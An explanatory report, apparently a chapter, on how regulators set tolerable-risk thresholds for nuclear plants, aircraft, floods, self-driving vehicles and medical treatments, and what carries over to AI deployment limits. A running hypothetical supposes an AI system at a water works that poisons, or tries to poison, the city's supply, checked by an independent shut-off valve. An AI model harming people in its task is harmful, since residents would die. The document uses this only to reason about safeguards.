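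People who make decisions separately can also end up with a combination they would have rejected as a whole. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they turned down give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so the possible win is larger and the possible loss is smaller. When another 86 people saw the combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one. A committee that votes on each release separately could make the same mistake.

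### Whether money, experience and reflection help

Real money has made little difference to reversals, although many economists expected them to disappear once people had a reason to think carefully. In Grether and Plott's experiment, the reversal rate among students' choices of the safer bet rose from 56% to 70% when they could win money. But they also chose that bet less often, so reversals stayed at about a quarter of all pairs. The stakes in these experiments were small. Nobody in the casino played with chips worth more than 25 cents, and the largest loss was $82.75. Larger sums might produce more care, but a panel that advises on a release usually has no money at stake.

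Market experience reduces preference reversals more effectively. Collins and James (2015) note that the effect survived Grether and Plott's changes to the method, but that Cox and Grether later reduced it. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) had people price bets in repeated auctions and showed them the results after each round. The usual reversals appeared at first, but by the fifth round the two kinds of reversal were about equally common, as random mistakes would produce. People may have learned what the bets were worth to them, or they may have moved towards the prices that others were paying.

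In either case, the remedy depends on quick, repeated feedback, which a water works cannot provide. If a system poisons the supply in 0.5% of years, residents will see it happen only once every 200 years on average.

Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students who had reversed their preferences in the third 1971 experiment and explained the inconsistency to them. On reflection, nine changed an answer, six after a little persuasion and three only when the experimenter showed how somebody could exploit them. In one interview transcript, a student picked the safer bet each time but finally priced the bolder bet at 550 points and the safer one at 400. An experimenter could sell him the bolder bet for 550, let him swap it for the safer one he prefers, and buy that back for 400. The student would have lost 150 points and would hold neither bet, and the experimenter could repeat the same trades.

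The other two students refused to change anything and insisted that their answers reflected how they felt. The nine who changed their answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the interviewer pressed harder on those who resisted, and some may have changed an answer to end the conversation. A student who agrees to be consistent also still has to decide whether to change the choice or the price.

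### Whether there is a preference to respect

Lichtenstein and Slovic paired bets with nearly the same average value, where a small effect from the method of asking can change the ranking. When one option was plainly better, as in the combined gambles, everybody chose it. The experiments therefore do not support a developer or regulator who argues that the public has no real preference about risk for a threshold to respect. A resident who wavers between a limit of 0.5% and one of 1% may firmly reject 5% however officials ask.

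Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman's results also suggest that the people who reversed usually had a consistent order of preference, which their choices reflected but their prices didn't. This is a reason to trust the panel's acceptance of Steady more than the twelve months it gave for Bold.

But we can't simply treat choices as true preferences and everything else as error. The disease problem involves no prices, and neither wording is the correct one. Some people probably have no settled view on whether to gamble with 600 lives until the question frames the decision. For them, a threshold based on a single question would partly reflect how its writer chose to word it.

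Handing the choice to experts would not avoid the problem, because Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. A company's safety staff or a regulator's officials may be just as sensitive to whether a report gives the number of people a system will protect or the number it will harm.

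## How regulators set acceptable risk for nuclear plants, aircraft and floods

Most regulators of older hazards looked up the risks people already lived with, set a limit at or below those risks, and asked for comments. Regulators in these fields did not measure anyone's risk attitude (γ) to set their limits.

### Tolerable and acceptable risk in Britain

Britain's framework began with the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of nuclear risk. He thought the guidelines should be based on public opinion. HSE produced a first version in 1988, invited comments and published them all. Michael Barnes's inquiry into a proposed nuclear station at Hinkley Point then examined the document, and HSE published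 the revised version as *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992).

HSE distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones, which people take more or less as they are. People live with a tolerable risk because it brings a benefit, and they expect somebody to keep reviewing it and reduce it where practicable. The limits below apply to one person's yearly risk of death.

| Limit | What it applies to | Where it came from |
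|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Workers in any industry | The most that large groups of workers ordinarily accepted |
| 1 in 10,000 | The public near any large plant | A tenth of the workers' limit |
| 1 in 100,000 | The public near a new nuclear station | Barnes's inquiry report |
| 1 in a million | Level at which a risk becomes broadly acceptable | A very small addition to the ordinary risks of life |

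HSE gave no argument for dividing the workers' limit by ten rather than five or fifty, though it noted that the result matched the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. Barnes had proposed 1 in 100,000 as the limit for the public. HSE adopted this as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because these stations could meet it, and kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for industry in general.

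If the risk is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, an operator must make it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The test comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine. An operator may refuse a safety measure only if the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which has since taken over nuclear safety from HSE, does not consider whether a particular operator can afford the measure.

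Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance a year of dying because of it. Over 40 years, the plant would kill 0.8 people on average, and a filter that halved the risk would save 0.4 lives. If a life is worth £2 million, the filter is worth £800,000, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it at any higher price. But HSE suggested at the Sizewell inquiry that an operator should be able to refuse only if costs exceeded benefits by a factor of about two where the public's risk was low, and ten where it was high. The operator would have to pay up to £1.6 million or £8 million for the filter. This factor accounts for much of the caution in British regulation. It resembles a loss ratio more than an aversion to chance, since it multiplies the value of each unit of safety however the risk is spread.

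The *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues* describes Parliament as defining the public attitude to major hazards, with advice from experts and the people affected. Parliament wrote the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" into law in 1974, but HSE chose the numbers, and the public commented on them afterwards.

The method's weakness is that it treats the risks people tolerate as evidence of what they would choose. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues called the method bootstrapping in *Acceptable Risk* (1981). People may tolerate the risk of a traffic accident because they have no other way to get to work. HSE itself accepted that people demand much lower levels of risk when others impose it on them.

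The UK government is revisiting how the nuclear sector applies the framework. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) found that operators and regulators were too risk-averse in applying ALARP, and that operators rarely challenged regulators' demands for fear of delay or damage to their reputation. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the review recommended that the government, not individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers promised that an expert panel would clarify the risk definitions by June 2026 and that legislation would define "grossly disproportionate". Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported at the end of September that the clarified definitions were more than 90 days late.

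In July, without waiting for the panel, ONR (2026) proposed that its inspectors stop seeking improvements once the yearly radiation dose to anyone off site was below 0.1 millisieverts, instead of 0.02. By HSE's 1992 figures, a dose of 1 millisievert a year carries a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 20,000. The proposal would therefore raise the yearly risk of death at which inspectors stop seeking improvements from about 1 in a million to 1 in 200,000. Ministers say they are not revising the tolerability framework itself, but a fivefold rise in that level changes how much risk the regulator accepts. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the government's reforms play down safety risks and rest on assumption instead of evidence.

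### The American safety goals

In 1954 Congress required "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear power and left the regulator to decide what that meant. For 25 years the regulator judged reactors safe enough without saying how much risk remained. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission and an internal inquiry urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to state its aims more clearly. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) describes what followed.

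The commissioners adopted two numerical goals in 1986:

- for an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents;
- for people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

At the time, about 1 in 2,000 Americans died in accidents each year and about 1 in 500 died of cancer. The goals therefore come to a yearly risk of about 1 in 2 million for accidental death and 1 in 500,000 for cancer death.

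The commissioners justified 0.1% by saying it was low enough that people near a plant would have no special concern. Others had compared nuclear power with everyday risks and reached very different numbers. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for an individual. Chauncey Starr of the utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute suggested an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 and a design target of 1 in 100 million. Even with everyday risks as a reference, someone still has to decide what fraction of them is acceptable.

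The NRC consulted more widely than HSE before settling on its numbers. According to NRC's *Safety Goals for the Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* (2001), it held two public workshops in 1981 and four public meetings in 1982, invited written comments, and then tried the goals out for two years. The workshops brought together industry, universities and public interest groups. The comments changed some details, but the 0.1% figure stayed the same from the first proposal to the final policy.

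Nobody can observe a risk of 1 in 2 million a year, so in 1987 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed a hierarchy of targets, from broad aims down to more practical limits. The broad aims were that nobody should bear a significant additional risk and that nuclear power should be about as safe as other ways of generating electricity, or safer. The two 0.1% goals came next, followed by a limit of 1 in a million a year on a large release of radiation, and then a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on a melted core. Engineers can estimate the chance of a melted core from the failure rates of pumps and valves, which takes much less guesswork than estimating deaths.

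The goals are a policy, not a regulation, and they alone do not decide whether a plant is licensed. But NRC notes that they influenced later rules, including the guidelines on when existing plants must add safety features. The goals cover only deaths, so a plant could meet both and still have a fairly high chance of an accident like the one at Fukushima in 2011, which caused no prompt deaths from radiation but drove more than 150,000 people from their homes.

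### One failure per billion flight hours

The aviation limit has the clearest derivation of all. Koessler and colleagues cite it in its American form: failures that would prevent a large aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Guidance from the European regulator explains where the figure comes from:

1. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes.
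2. About a tenth of these accidents came from failures of the aircraft's systems, which is one per 10 million hours.
3. New designs should do no worse than that.
4. An aircraft has about 100 possible system failures that would be catastrophic, so each may happen at most once per billion hours.

According to the guidance itself, the number 100 is arbitrary. If an aircraft had 1,000 such failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, it would crash ten times as often as intended. Regulators divided the total equally so that they could judge whether one system was safe enough before engineers had analysed the whole aircraft.

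British and French authorities developed this approach for Concorde, and American and European regulators later adopted it with the help of working groups that included manufacturers. Passengers could comment on draft rules like anyone else, but nobody surveyed them about how much risk they wanted to take. The risk attitude behind the limit is that new aircraft should be no more dangerous than old ones.

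A limit per flight hour also doesn't limit the total number of crashes. One accident per 10 million hours means five crashes a year from system failures if the industry flies 50 million hours a year, and ten if it flies 100 million. The public sees the number of crashes, so a growing industry has to keep lowering its accident rate to maintain its reputation.

Applying the limit also depends on classifying failures correctly. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond in time to a malfunction of the 737 MAX's automatic nose-down system, so it did not classify the malfunction as catastrophic. The one-in-a-billion limit therefore did not apply to that malfunction, which contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

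### Limits on accidents that kill many people

All these limits apply to one person or one flight and ignore whether people die separately or together. Suppose the city's water works supplies 100,000 people, the AI system has a 1% chance a year of poisoning the supply, and a poisoning would kill one resident in 100. Each resident's yearly risk of death is then 1 in 10,000, just within Britain's maximum for a member of the public, but the city has a 1% chance each year of losing 1,000 people at once.

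To control such cases, regulators use an FN curve. For each number of deaths N, it gives the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. A regulator can draw a limit line that the curve must not cross:

F(N) ≤ C / N^a.

The constant C sets the general level of risk, and the exponent a measures risk aversion. If a is 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare, so each death counts equally regardless of the accident's size. If a is 2, such an accident must be a hundred times as rare, so each death in a 100-person accident counts ten times as much as a death in a 10-person accident.

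In the 1980s, the Dutch government chose an exponent of 2 for chemical plants and other hazardous sites. Its line starts at a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for ten deaths. The table compares this line with one that starts at the same point but has an exponent of 1, and with a British line explained below.

| Deaths in one accident | Falling as 1/N | Dutch line, 1/N² | British line |
|---|---|---|---|
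| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 |

#### Where the exponents came from

In 1980 the American Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had proposed a much milder exponent, raising the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2. An accident that killed 100 people would then count as 251 equivalent deaths, and one that killed 1,000 as 3,981. The committee also proposed that operators spend up to $5 million to prevent each equivalent early death, so the limit would have been $5 million to prevent a single death and nearly $20 million per person to prevent an accident that killed 1,000. The committee wanted to give the industry a reason to reduce the potential for catastrophe, and it offered the figure as a starting point for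 discussion. The NRC left the exponent, an explicit risk-aversion parameter, out of its goals.

Dutch officials justified their exponent by arguing that large accidents disrupt society more than in proportion to the number of deaths. That supports an exponent above 1, but it doesn't explain why the number should be 2 rather than 1.2 or 1.5. Vrijling, van Hengel and Houben offered a mathematical reason in *A framework for risk evaluation* (1995). They measured the risk of an activity as

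expected deaths + k × standard deviation,

with k = 3 as the measure of risk aversion. If a site has a small probability p of an accident that kills N people, the standard deviation is about N√p. For ten deaths at 1 in 100,000, that is 0.032, and for 100 deaths at 1 in 10 million it is again 0.032. The expected deaths are only 0.0001 and 0.00001, so they hardly matter. A limit on this measure is in effect a limit on N√p, and therefore requires p to fall as 1/N².

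The square comes from the decision to measure risk by the standard deviation, and the derivation does not justify that decision. At a single site, k, the number labelled risk aversion, affects how strict the limit is but has almost no influence on the slope.

#### Criticism of the limit lines

Evans and Verlander objected to such lines altogether in *What is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (1997), arguing that they lead to inconsistent decisions. For example, Plant A has one possible accident, which would kill 100 people and has a yearly probability of 1.5 in 10 million, so it fails the Dutch limit of 1 in 10 million. Plant B has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident, which would usually kill ten people, but the chance of one that kills 100 is exactly 1 in 10 million. Plant B passes because the line checks each size of accident separately and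 doesn't add them up. Yet Plant B would kill about seven times as many people as Plant A on average. It is still the worse plant if a 100-death accident counts a hundred times as much as a 10-death one, the weight implied by the Dutch exponent.

The exponent also may not describe a risk attitude. An official might compare one certain accident that kills 100 people with ten certain accidents that kill ten each. If she thinks the single accident is worse, perhaps because it would overwhelm the hospitals, the exponent reflects her values. If she is indifferent but still wants the 1/N² line, it reflects her attitude to risk. The Dutch argument about disruption concerns values, so the best-known example of a regulator writing down its risk aversion may instead reflect its values.

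The limit proved too rigid, so in the 1990s the Dutch government turned it into a guide value, which local authorities could exceed if they gave reasons. Since 2024, Dutch planning law has relied mainly on fixed zones around hazardous sites, where authorities must consider extra protection.

#### What Britain chose instead

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) looked for large risks that the country had already accepted. After safety improvements, the chemical and oil plants on Canvey Island in the Thames had about a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties. The designers of the Thames Barrier had to keep the yearly chance of a freak tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000. HSE concluded in 1992 that 1 in 1,000 a year was roughly the highest risk of an unavoidable major disaster that Britain would tolerate, and that people might reasonably demand a lower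 risk from nuclear power because they could choose to do without it.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended the framework to other industries after a consultation that drew more than 150 responses. It set a limit at a single point, treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. When British risk assessors need a whole line, they usually extend this point in proportion to 1/N, which gives the last column of the table. The water works, with its 1% chance of killing 1,000 people, would exceed that line a thousandfold, and Ana's limit of 2% and Ben's of 0.5% would both be far above it.

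Britain gives large accidents extra weight through the ALARP test. According to HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance on major industrial hazards, judgements about gross disproportion should reflect the possibility of many people dying at once. An operator may therefore have to spend more per life to prevent a large accident than a small one. HSE gives no exponent for this extra weight, so outsiders cannot check how much more.

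The British line is 100 times as lenient as the Dutch one at ten deaths and 10,000 times as lenient at 1,000. These ratios overstate the difference in caution, because a numerical limit can mean quite different things in different legal systems. Ben Ale, a Dutch risk researcher, pointed out in *Tolerable or Acceptable* (2005) that a British operator who meets the limit still has to reduce the risk further, whereas Dutch operators and authorities tend to treat meeting the limit as sufficient.

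#### Whether the public wants extra weight on large accidents

Surveys give little support to an exponent of 2. *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (Jones-Lee and Loomes, 1995) found that people in London would pay about 50% more to prevent a death on the Underground than one on the roads, mainly because Underground passengers have little control over their safety. The possibility of many deaths at once did not significantly increase what they would pay. In *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion* (Rheinberger, 2010), members of the public and hazard experts chose between accidents with between one and 100 deaths, and neither group was averse to the larger accidents.

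Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem adds weak evidence against the preference that a 1/N² limit assumes, which is to avoid gambles that could kill many people at once. When the options were described as deaths, most people chose a gamble that could lose everybody over a certain but smaller loss. The evidence is weak because most people made the opposite choice when the same options were described as lives saved.

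Large accidents clearly provoke stronger reactions. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argued in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984) that these reactions depend less on the number of deaths than on what an accident suggests about future risk. A train crash with many victims may change little if people understand how it happened, while a small accident in an unfamiliar technology suggests that worse could follow. Three Mile Island killed nobody but transformed the American nuclear industry. If they are right, no exponent on the number of deaths, N, can represent what the public cares about, and a regulator who picks a high exponent on the public's behalf is guessing at its preferences.

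### Dutch flood standards

The Dutch took a different approach to floods, although floods could kill many more people. In 1953 the North Sea broke through the dykes and killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands. The government appointed an expert committee, for which the mathematician David van Dantzig calculated how high a dyke should be. His answer, published as *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956), was to keep raising the dyke until the next centimetre cost more than the flood damage it would prevent.

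Suppose that each metre of height costs €100 million and cuts the yearly chance of a flood to a tenth. A flood would do €10 billion of damage, and the discount rate is 2%. The best yearly flood probability is then

p = (cost per metre × discount rate) / (2.3 × damage),

where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of ten. This gives 2 million divided by 23 billion, or about 1 in 11,500.

The cost-benefit calculation is risk-neutral and leads to a limit on flood probability that falls in proportion to 1/damage, like an FN line with an exponent of 1. If a flood would do ten times the damage, the best probability is a tenth as high. For the most populous part of the country, the committee's analysts calculated a flood probability of about 1 in 125,000 a year. The committee chose a design water level with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, because it reasoned that a sound dyke would not fail as soon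 as the water reached that level.

In 2008 another government committee proposed making all the standards ten times as strict. Eijgenraam and colleagues tested the idea in *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* (2014) and found that only three regions needed much stricter standards. Limiting the work to those regions would save about €7.8 billion. The analysis showed what a general wish to be more careful would cost, though it did not reveal anybody's risk attitude.

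Since 2017, the law has combined the two kinds of limit. By 2050, everyone behind a dyke should have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying in a flood. Parliament set stricter standards where a flood would do great economic damage, kill many people at once or hit vital infrastructure. The ministry worked out the details with the regional water boards and provinces. The strictest ordinary standard allows a flood once in 100,000 years.

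Dutch policy has been much stricter on chemical plants than on floods. A flood in the west of the country could kill more than 1,000 people. The 1/N² line for chemical plants would allow a disaster of that size once in a billion years, and the standard for even the best dykes is 10,000 times as lenient. The government also limited a neighbour's yearly risk of death from a chemical plant to 1 in a million, a tenth of what it allows from floods. There are reasons for treating the two differently, since higher dykes are expensive and the sea is a natural hazard, but we can't infer a single Dutch attitude to risk from these thresholds.

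### Standards that compare a new system with an old one

A regulator can avoid naming an acceptable risk by requiring a new system to be at least as safe as whatever it replaces. French railways have long used such a rule, and the aviation limit also began that way.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is the example closest to AI. Ministers must write safety principles designed to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that their use makes the roads safer overall. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had consulted the public three times between 2018 and 2021 and considered several standards, including one that required vehicles only to be safer than the average driver. They concluded that ministers should choose the standard because the question is political. The act also requires ministers to consult organisations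 that represent road users, road safety groups and businesses before putting the principles to Parliament.

The choice of comparison matters because the average includes drunk, tired and reckless drivers. Suppose careful drivers cause three deaths per billion miles and drivers overall cause five. A vehicle that causes four would pass a test based on the average driver and fail one based on the careful driver. Replacing all drivers with it would prevent a fifth of deaths, so the stricter standard would allow deaths that the vehicle would have prevented.

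A comparative standard does not make the evidence easier to gather either. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was as safe as American drivers. A death rate also hides correlated failures, such as a faulty software update that affects every vehicle at once.

### What carries over to AI

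The structure of the British framework may be the most useful thing to borrow for AI. A deployment gate has a single threshold, and a developer whose model passes has no further duty under it. With an upper limit, a lower level and an ALARP duty in between, a developer who met the limit would still have to add any safeguard whose cost was not grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The NRC's hierarchy is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommend for AI, with capability thresholds in place of the limit on core melts. They name American nuclear regulation as an exception to the usual practice of comparing risk estimates directly with a limit, because the NRC uses its goals to work out which safety measures are adequate.

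The numbers themselves are much harder to transfer to AI. Aviation regulators could start from one serious accident per million flight hours because thousands of aircraft had already flown and some had crashed. Developers have no such record for catastrophic harm from AI, and models change so quickly that last year's incidents may not help predict next year's. Nuclear engineers also had little accident data, so they estimated the risk of a meltdown from the failure rates of individual parts. An AI model does not have separate parts with known failure rates.

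HSE had difficulty even with ordinary software. In 1992 it thought that the best anyone could justifiably claim for a computer system in a reactor was one failure per 10,000 demands, because engineers could never test all the possible inputs. It therefore required a simpler backup that did not depend on software. The same approach would work at the water works. If the AI system tries to poison the supply in 1% of years and an independent shut-off valve fails once in 1,000 times, the yearly risk falls to 1 in 100,000. A similar backup is harder to devise for a general-purpose model that millions of people use for different things.

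Limits on large accidents also depend on knowing roughly how bad an accident can be. HSE chose a nuclear accident with between 100 and 1,000 deaths as its reference, and the property behind a dyke limits the damage a flood can do. Some harms that people fear from AI have no such bound. If the two lines in the table are extended from ten deaths to eight billion, the 1/N line allows human extinction with a yearly probability of about 1 in 80 trillion, and the Dutch line allows a probability almost a billion times smaller. No test could show that a model met either limit, and the choice of exponent, for which there is little evidence even at 100 deaths, would almost entirely determine how strict the limit was.

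The exposed population is also different. The NRC could protect the people within a mile of a reactor and assume that everyone farther away was safer, but distance gives no protection from a widely available AI model. A limit on individual risk is also little use to a regulator. If each of eight billion people has a yearly risk of 1 in a million, that could mean 8,000 separate deaths a year or a 1 in a million chance that everybody dies. HSE would call the individual risk broadly acceptable in both cases. A regulator of AI would therefore also need to limit total harm, and to apply that limit to all models together. HSE faced a smaller version of this problem, since any reactor in a national programme could cause the accident. In 1988 it suggested a limit for the whole programme, but by 1992 it had concluded that nobody could say how many future reactors would be tolerable, and it went back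 to limiting each plant.

Finally, these limits work because regulators can enforce them. A reactor needs a licence, an airliner needs a certificate, and a self-driving vehicle in Britain will need an authorisation. HSE could refuse a licence without interference from industry or government departments, unless a minister formally directed it. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds for AI, but most AI developers can release a model without anyone's permission. If a government published a limit without a body that could examine a model and refuse its release, the developer would still decide whether the limit had been met.

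## Using patients' tolerance for risk to set the standard for treatments

The regulators of reactors, aircraft and dykes set their limits without measuring how much risk the exposed people were willing to take. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs and medical devices, has sometimes asked patients how much risk they would accept. At least twice, their willingness to take a risk was part of the argument for letting a treatment pass.

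### The Maestro obesity device

The Maestro implant sends electrical pulses to the vagus nerve near the stomach so that the patient feels full sooner. The FDA approved it in January 2015 for severely obese adults who had failed to lose enough weight on a supervised programme.

The main trial randomly assigned 239 people to a working device or a sham one and measured how much of their excess weight (everything above a body mass index, or BMI, of 25) they lost in a year. Innolitics' *MAESTRO RECHARGEABLE SYSTEM* reproduces FDA's summary of the results.

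| Measure at 12 months | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra loss of excess weight compared with the sham group | More than 10 points | 8.5 points (95% interval 3.1 to 13.9) |
| Device patients who lost at least 20% of their excess weight | 55% | 52.5% |
| Device patients who lost at least 25% | 45% | 38.3% |
| Serious adverse events related to the device or therapy | Below 15% | 3.7% |

The device beat the sham and was safe enough, but it missed all three effectiveness targets. The first was demanding because the whole confidence interval for the gap between device and sham had to lie above 10 points. With this much scatter in the data, the observed gap would have had to exceed 15 points.

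FDA approved the device anyway. According to its announcement, which Drug Discovery and Development reprinted, an advisory panel had found the 18-month results encouraging and judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. The gap had grown to 13.5 points at 18 months, though only 72% of the device group and 55% of the sham group were still taking part. FDA also considered a survey it had sponsored, in which a group of patients said they would accept the risks of such an implant for the weight loss it was likely to bring.

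### How the survey turned choices into a limit

*Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making* (Ho, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2015) describes the survey of 540 American adults with a BMI of at least 30. It was a discrete-choice experiment, in which people choose between hypothetical products that differ in several features, such as the amount of weight lost, how long the loss lasts and the risk of death. Researchers then fit a statistical model to the choices to estimate how much each feature matters to people.

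Suppose a device gains 2 points in the model for each percentage point of body weight lost, and loses 5 points for each 0.01% risk of death and 10 points for the operation. A device with a 0.02% risk of death scores −20 points before any weight loss, so it must reduce body weight by at least 10% to be worth having. A device that reduces body weight by 15% gains 30 points for the weight loss, and patients would accept it up to a 0.04% risk of death. MDIC's *Patient Centered Benefit-Risk Project Report* (2015), from a partnership between FDA and the device industry, calls these limits the minimum acceptable benefit and the maximum acceptable risk.

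In the real survey, a risk-tolerant patient would accept a 0.01% risk of death for a loss of about 10% of body weight that lasted five years. It is unclear whether Maestro met that standard. The average participant in the trial had a BMI of 40.9, so the device group's loss of 24.4% of excess weight was about 9.5% of body weight. But the sham group, which received the same diet and exercise counselling, lost about 6.2%, so the device itself added only about 3.3 points. There were no five-year results. Although no participant died, a trial with 162 people in the device group can only show that the risk of death is probably below about 1.8%, which is 180 times the risk in the survey example.

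The survey could measure what benefit patients would want in return for a given risk, but it could not show that Maestro provided that benefit. *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions*, from RTI International, which ran the survey with FDA, concedes that nobody can say how much the survey influenced the approval. FDA might have approved the device on the panel's advice alone.

FDA described the policy behind the approval in a blog post that JD Supra quotes. The agency may approve a device for a particular group if well-informed patients in that group would value its benefits more than its risks, even if the average patient would not want it.

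### Natalizumab's withdrawal and return

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, is a monthly infusion for multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease in which the immune system damages the nerves. FDA approved it in November 2004, after a trial in which it cut relapses by about 68% compared with a placebo. Within three months, doctors found a rare and usually fatal brain infection, PML, in patients taking the drug. The manufacturer stopped selling it and FDA halted the trials. A review of the records put the total at about three cases among 3,000 patients, or 1 in 1,000.

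Before a public hearing in March 2006, FDA staff wrote that it was unclear for which patients the balance of risk and benefit would be acceptable, mainly because the risk of PML was so uncertain (quoted in *Psychiatric Times*). More than 40 patients came, most of them to ask for the drug's return (Wray, *PR View*). The family of Anita Smith, who had died of PML while taking the drug, opposed its return. The advisory committee voted unanimously to bring it back. *Uncertainty in Benefit and Risk* (Temple 2014), a presentation by a senior FDA official, describes the testimony as powerful and notes that the patients were well aware the infection could kill them. The committee also based its vote on two years of data showing that the drug worked.

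FDA allowed sales again in June 2006 for patients with relapsing MS, generally those for whom other treatments had failed. Patients could not combine the drug with others that affect the immune system. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* explains that they also had to discuss the risks with a doctor and enrol in a monitoring programme. Jones and Katz, in *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, add that patients received a written guide and went through a checklist before every infusion. If a clinic did not return the checklist, the company normally sent no more of the drug for that patient.

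The patients at the 2006 hearing accepted a risk of 1 in 1,000, but they did not know how large the risk was. The estimate came from three cases in 3,000 patients, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 2.9 per 1,000, and few people had taken the drug for more than two years. By September 2013 there had been 401 cases. Among patients who carried antibodies to the virus and had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system, the risk in the third and fourth years of treatment was 13 in 1,000, well above what patients had agreed to in 2006.

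But the monitoring programme counted both the infections and the patients treated, which is how FDA discovered who was most at risk. The agency could then update the warnings, and patients could decide again with better information. Without the monitoring, their agreement in 2006 would have been a much weaker justification for years of treatment.

### Replacing the 2.5% limit

Neither approval changed the statistical standard for trials. By custom, a trial's pass mark is high enough that a useless treatment has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, consider this figure arbitrary, since it is the same for every disease. They propose calculating the limit by Bayesian decision analysis, which works as follows:

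1. Assume that a drug either has a benefit of a stated size or does nothing except cause side effects, and give each possibility a probability. They use 50%.
2. Put a cost on each error, on a scale where death counts as 1. Approving a useless drug costs 0.07 per patient, a figure from US data on harm caused by medical treatment. Rejecting an effective drug costs as much as the disease itself does under current treatment, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer.
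3. For each possible trial size and pass mark, multiply the chance of each error by its cost and by the number of patients affected. Add the harm done during the trial, when some participants take a useless drug or everyone waits for an effective one.
4. Choose the trial size and pass mark with the lowest total. The chance that a useless drug reaches this pass mark is the new limit.

For a given trial size, the best pass mark is

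m/2 + ln(p₀c₁ / p₁c₂) / m.

Here p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities that the drug is useless and effective, respectively, c₁ and c₂ are the losses from approving a useless drug and rejecting an effective one, and m is the average test score of an effective drug. A useless drug scores 0 on average, and scores for both kinds of drug have a standard deviation of 1.

For pancreatic cancer, the best trial has 1,027 patients in each group, which makes m about 2.83. If the two errors were equally harmful, the pass mark would be halfway between 0 and 2.83, at 1.42. Because a wrong rejection does ten times as much harm as a wrong approval, the pass mark falls to about 0.59, and a useless drug has a 27.9% chance of reaching it.

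| Disease | Cost of a wrong rejection | Limit on false approval |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The final version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

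The strict limit for prostate cancer comes mainly from the size of the trial. The best trial is more than twice as large as the one for pancreatic cancer, partly because more people have the disease and partly because waiting for an effective drug does less harm when a disease is milder. A large trial can use a strict limit without rejecting many effective drugs. Even if both errors were equally harmful, the limit for a trial of that size would be only 1.5%.

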